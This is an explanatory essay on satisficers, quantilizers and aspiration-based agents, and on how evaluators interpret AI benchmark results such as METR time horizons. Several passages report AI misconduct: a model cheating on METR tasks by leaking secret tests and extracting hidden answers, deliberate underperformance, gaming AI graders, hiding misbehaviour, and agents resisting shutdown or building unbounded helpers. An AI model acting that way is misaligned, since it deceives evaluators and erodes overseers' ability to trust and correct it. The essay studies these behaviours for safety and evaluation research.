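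Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 50% each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that would be happy with two of the three outcomes prefers the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, compared with an 80% chance in the second. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

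Near-absolute power is an exception. If an agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, few other positions could serve its goals better. Tarsney expects most maximisers to be tempted by such power unless they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it or their prospects are already very good. In a world of many competing agents, where none could hope to gain such power, instrumental convergence would be much less informative.

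Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so the conclusion about near-absolute power does not automatically extend to other agents. A satisficer that wants nine paperclips and can reliably get them gains nothing from controlling the world. Whether it seeks control anyway depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer chooses at random, so it will usually seek power if most of the acceptable plans involve seeking it. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may never reach the power-seeking plans if its search starts with ordinary ones.

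### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that makes this choice explicit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash. Its operators value avoiding a crash, and the omission may matter more the harder the system maximises.

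Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions careful human traders would take. It ranks those actions by utility and picks at random from the best fraction, q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%, and the actions in that group keep their relative probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it behaves more and more like a maximiser limited to actions the traders might take.

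Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards the worse actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. Therefore, for every action:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

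expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

This holds even if nobody can say which actions are harmful. Suppose the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, and the scores it produces are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
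| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 |

Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the average score by only 0.045 but allows ten times as much harm. The harm reaches its limit only if all the harmful actions are among the highest-scoring ones. That could happen if, for example, causing a crash were the best way to make money.

The bound depends on conditions that may be hard to meet. The trusted distribution must be safe. If one action in a million causes a million units of harm, the expected harm from that action alone is 1. An action must also do no more harm when the quantilizer takes it than when a person does, which may not hold because a person might notice a problem halfway through and stop. If the system learns the distribution from data and gives harmful actions a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the bound doubles.

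Quantilizers are even harder to keep safe on long tasks. If a quantilizer chooses a complete plan once, a harmful plan can become up to 1/q times as likely. If it chooses each of ten steps separately, the factors multiply, and a harmful sequence can become up to (1/q)¹⁰ times as likely, which is 1,024 times even with q = 0.5.

In a reply to comments on Forethought's newsletter, someone involved in a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called how to train a quantilizer an open problem. A rough version is easy to run once the trusted distribution exists. A developer can sample 100 answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, which makes any harmful answer at most 100 times as likely as in a single sample. The hard part is obtaining a distribution that people have good reason to trust, especially for tasks no person has done.

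Turner and Tadepalli's result covers quantilizers too, but only when the trusted distribution makes every option equally likely. A different distribution can reverse the result. If the ghost has a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 survives at most 4% of the time, whatever values the outcomes have. Similarly, if trusted people almost never try to seize control, a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely try either, however many outcomes that choice could lead to. Its safety therefore comes mainly from the people it imitates rather than from not maximising.

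### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), by Simon Dima, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, describes an agent that is given an aspiration instead of a utility function to maximise. An aspiration is a range within which the expected value of some measure should fall.

With a single measure, the method first works out the lowest and highest expected values that the agent could reach after each action. It then gives each action its own aspiration by shifting the original range up or down until it fits between those limits, and shrinking it if necessary. For example, suppose the agent should produce between 45 and 55 units on average:

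| Action | What the agent could reach afterwards | Aspiration after this action |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| B | 30 to 100 | 45 to 55 |
| C | 60 to 100 | 60 to 70 |

The agent can take action B, or toss a coin between A and C, because the aspirations of A and C average to a range of 45 to 55. Either way, it carries the new aspiration into the next step and repeats the process. To handle several measures at once, the method replaces the ranges with triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

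This suits tasks in which more is not better, such as those in the BioBlue experiments. But the guarantee covers only the expected value. An agent that ends with no units half the time and 100 units the other half averages 50, but never has between 40 and 60 in stock. A designer could reduce this problem by adding a second measure, such as the squared distance from 50, and setting a low target for it.

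A modest target also doesn't ensure modest methods. An agent with the goal of making a fixed number of paperclips might still try to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. Many plans would usually satisfy an aspiration, and Heitzig wants the agent to choose among them using explicit safety criteria rather than at random. Much of the agent's safety then depends on how good those criteria are, just as a quantilizer's safety depends on the people it imitates.

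### Would a satisficer remain one?

Even if a limited system is safe at first, it might replace itself with something less limited. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it wants nine paperclips, for example, it stops once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. Armstrong argues as follows:

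1. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not.
2. So, by the satisficer's own measure, having a maximiser at work is at least as good as having a satisficer at work, unless others penalise maximisers.
3. If a satisficer has some complicated plan that would reach its target, turning itself into a maximiser and letting that carry out the plan would reach the target too.
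4. For a system that can modify itself, this may be the easier route.

One of the comments describes a case in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally the Satisficer, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. If she were a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and her expected total would be nine, so she turns herself into one.

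Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy at the start instead of one move at a time. She would then plan to turn down the nine paperclips and keep to the plan. But she would behave just as a maximiser would, so an observer of the game would see no difference.

Other commenters object to the word "want", because a satisficer that can already reach its target has no reason to change. This is correct, but a weaker form of Armstrong's argument still works, because the satisficer has no reason not to change either. Suppose it picks a new plan at random every day from those that meet its target, and 1% of these plans involve becoming a maximiser. After 100 days, the chance that it has become one is about 63%. The change would probably be permanent, since a maximiser would expect a worse result if it changed back.

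Much of the dispute concerns what "satisficer" means. Armstrong's agent caps its expected number of paperclips, so it accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips, which is worth 10 on average. Another agent could cap the value of each outcome at nine paperclips and maximise the average. The same gamble would then be worth only 0.009, so this agent would prefer nine certain paperclips. It would not want to become an unlimited paperclip maximiser, but only because it already maximises a different, bounded quantity. Armstrong notes that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively, since each check makes it slightly more certain that it has enough.

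An upper limit gives an agent a better reason to stay as it is. One commenter suggests a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, because that would overshoot the range. Aspiration-based agents have the same protection if they count everything that results from their actions, including the output of any machine they build. Such an agent might still build a machine that does everything possible to keep the number within the range, including preventing people from interfering.

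A satisficer may be more likely to build a maximiser than to become one. Another commenter points out that a simple way to meet a target is often to create a helper that gathers resources without limit. The helper would continue after the satisficer's target was met, because it has no stopping condition. Someone else replies that a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. Both are reasonable guesses about different situations, and the definition of a satisficer does not determine which plan it would choose.

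For a quantilizer, the bound limits the chance of building a maximiser but does not rule it out. That chance is at most 1/q times what it is under the trusted distribution. It may be very small if the trusted people are accountants, but could be larger if they are AI researchers, since some of them may build powerful optimisers as part of their job.

Armstrong's argument therefore applies most strongly to satisficers that can modify themselves or build other systems, set no upper limit on the outcomes they accept, and choose arbitrarily among acceptable plans. It gives less reason to worry about a language model that cannot change its weights, although such a model may still be able to write and run another program.

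### Dangerous plans without dangerous goals

A writer known as Veedrac makes that possibility the centre of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The post imagines a very capable language model that only predicts text. It has no wants, no memory between uses and no ability to plan beyond a few seconds of thought. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program that does the following:

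1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs all of that code.

The program has a goal and takes actions to achieve it, so it is a simple agent, even though the model that wrote it is not. The program was a good answer to the question because running an agent is an effective way to get things done. The model had no goal of becoming an agent when it wrote the program.

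In the story, the user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if someone did. It could crash, or place a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, copies of the program improve one another until they form a powerful system devoted to paperclips. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, because it could suggest calling a different model. Even if the user asked only for advice about running a factory, a good enough answer might still involve a technology that could kill everyone.

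The story shows that a model's lack of goals does not by itself make its answers safe to carry out, but it does not show that dangerous answers are likely. A model that has learned to predict ordinary text should mostly give ordinary answers, such as buying paperclips online, like a quantilizer with q = 1. The dangerous answer appears when the user asks for something better, which has a similar effect to lowering q. Veedrac also calls it pure coincidence that building a self-improving agent is such a good answer, since nobody trained the model to give answers so much better than its training examples. How often a real model would give such an answer is an empirical question. The worst case also requires the program to work, even though the model knew so little about its own computer that it had to invent the command for calling itself.

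The story stays harmless because the user decides not to run the code. Veedrac accepts that this makes such a model safer than an agent that actively tries to get its code run. But developers now routinely let language models run the code they write, often without anyone reading it first. In those systems, the same answer would take effect immediately, even if the model had no goal of its own.

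## How should evaluators read weak or inconsistent results?

To find out how often a model would write a dangerous program, evaluators have to test it many times. If they see no dangerous programs, they may have run too few tests. If the model does badly at ordinary tasks, the test may be flawed.

### Why did it score badly?

Suppose a purchasing agent finds the cheapest offer in only 40% of tests. Evaluators can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

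| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the ability | Test it separately on reading prices, adding delivery charges and comparing totals | It keeps failing at one of these, even with more time and clearer instructions |
| It makes little effort | Tell it to check every supplier, and give it more tokens | It checks more offers and finds the cheapest more often |
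| The prompt or the tools are poor | Reword the request, or repair the tool that fetches prices | The score rises with no other change |
| It has a different objective | Vary the delivery times of the offers | It reliably picks the fastest offer |
| The answer key is wrong | Have people work out the answers again | The key rejects correct choices |

Lack of ability is the hardest of these to establish. An agent that fails a hundred times may still have the ability if nobody has found the right prompt, whereas one success that can't be luck is enough to show it. Testing each part of a task separately, as Everitt and colleagues did to measure goal-directedness, gives firmer evidence because failure on a simple part has fewer other explanations.

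METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checks for several of these causes before it publishes a result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its work, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check whether it had enough tokens. They keep the two sets separate because a scaffold adjusted on the final tasks might fit only those tasks. A model may also underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, partly because of an AI review of the model's reasoning.

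Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effects of prompts and tools separately. They tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on GAIA and part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and handling files, and the part of τ-bench they used simulates an airline's customer service. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, changed the format of data, and reworded each request in five ways. Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats, but many did worse when only the wording changed. A score based on one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle real users, who might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

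Errors in the answer key also affected the results. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues relied on the other 26. Models were clearly more accurate on these tasks. They also looked less overconfident, because the faulty key had counted some confident, correct answers as wrong.

### One agent, several runs

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and each run is independent, then over five runs:

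- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%
- the chance of five successes is 0.8⁵ = 33%

Someone could truthfully describe this agent as almost certain to do the task or as unable to do it dependably. An average of 80% could also mean either that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task or that it always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases with a measure of outcome consistency, which averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task.

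| Agent | Average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Trying again helps the first agent a great deal and the second not at all.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, although Rabanser and colleagues had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. But a model that fails every time also gets a perfect consistency score, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeated failure.

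Detecting rare events takes far more runs. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 100 runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Evaluators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a company that runs the agent 10,000 times should expect it to happen about ten times.

If a system causes no harm in 100 test runs, evaluators still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate of nearly 3%, or almost 300 harmful acts in 10,000 runs. Even that limit assumes that the test resembles real use, since a system that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

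### Best, average or worst?

To find out whether a model can do something at all, evaluators should look at its best result over several runs. The best result is also the relevant one when the user is a criminal who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But it is evidence of ability only if the model is unlikely to succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

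The average is a better measure of usefulness, as long as evaluators include the cost of checking. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task, the agent costs $5 per run and checking its work costs $10. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, using it and paying the person to redo the failures costs $35 on average. If nobody checks and each mistake costs $1,000, the average cost is $205. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

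Safety depends on rare, severe outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. They also report violations by severity, which is more useful to anyone deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds.

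Newer models committed far fewer violations in these tests, and severe ones were rare. But running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, which would miss an event that happens once in 1,000 runs 88% of the time.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much the required success rate can change a result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model itself can work.

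METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. If h is the 50% horizon, t is the time a person needs for a task and k is the steepness of the curve, then:

P(success) = σ(k × log₂(h / t))

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore makes the horizon almost eleven times shorter. These two figures imply a k of about 0.41, and extending the same curve gives:

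| Required success rate | Time a person needs for the task |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row shows how fragile such an extension is. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies on its page that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success levels. Both points can be true, since Marcus's is about how reliable models are now and METR's is about how fast they are improving. If both horizons doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's levels, the long-run rate METR found in 2025, the 80% horizon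 would take about two years to reach Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That growth is not guaranteed, because Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models.

The 80% figure may also be less precise than it looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. A small improvement could therefore move a horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but a much larger improvement would be needed to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

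METR's estimates have become less certain as models have come to solve most of its tasks. It put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, so the upper bound was less than five times the lower. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold difference. Few of the tasks are very long, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take over eight hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The choice of statistical method also matters more now. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, some recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less (METR, 2026).

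### When cheating raises the score

In June 2026, METR could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a different reason. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

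METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 67% if they leave out the tasks where it cheated. Leaving those tasks out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

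A run that copies the hidden answer scores well without doing the intended task. An observer who counts such runs as failures might think the model is weak or erratic, while one who treats the score as the objective would see a very effective optimiser.

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant for someone who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model can do. Cheating can hide either ability or a lack of it, so evaluators could close the loophole and run the task again to see whether the model can solve it. To measure how readily the model cheats, they could leave the loophole open and change the instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

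METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warns that seeing less misbehaviour in a future model would not necessarily be good news, because the model might have learned to hide it.

The blogger Zvi describes similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* says that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what users want, and that it seems very good at producing answers an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's assessment, but anyone can check it by having people who know what the user wanted grade the same answers.

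METR has started to use people as judges for some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, covers abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks have fewer hidden answers for models to steal, but the scores depend on the judges' standards.

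### Can people tell where a model will fail?

The length of a task is a weak guide to whether a model will fail at it. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who knew only a task's length could predict the result little better than chance, while one who knew which third it belonged to would be right about 83% of the time, even if results on the mixed tasks were random. Evaluators can learn which third a task belongs to by repeating it, although a few runs may mislead them, because an agent with a 90% success rate will succeed six times out of six more than half the time.

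Knowing the kind of work also helps predict whether an agent will succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete, without help, 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching the runs and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve finished models. A researcher who always expected agents to succeed at monitoring and fail at the other two would be right between 65% and 79% of the time. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction, so people may not recognise a failure when they see one.

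Benchmarks can also mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measurements and a general index of capability are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam reports that specialists may be up to ten times faster. Even correcting for a full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but he estimated the size of that allowance himself.

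Experts can also underestimate how fast abilities will improve. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach about 68 hours by December. These figures don't show which tasks a model will fail, but people who rely on last year's experience may expect failures that no longer occur.

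Users could instead ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after each task and checked two properties. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which it gives 70% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent may have one property without the other:

| Agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure | Combined score |
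|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Well calibrated, no discrimination | 70% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Overconfident, perfect discrimination | 90% | 80% | 0.80 |

The combined score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. The two agents score almost the same, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. Once the user knows how its confidence relates to its results, they can catch every failure by checking the answers with confidence below 85%.

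Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, a user can therefore roughly estimate how many answers are wrong without knowing which ones.
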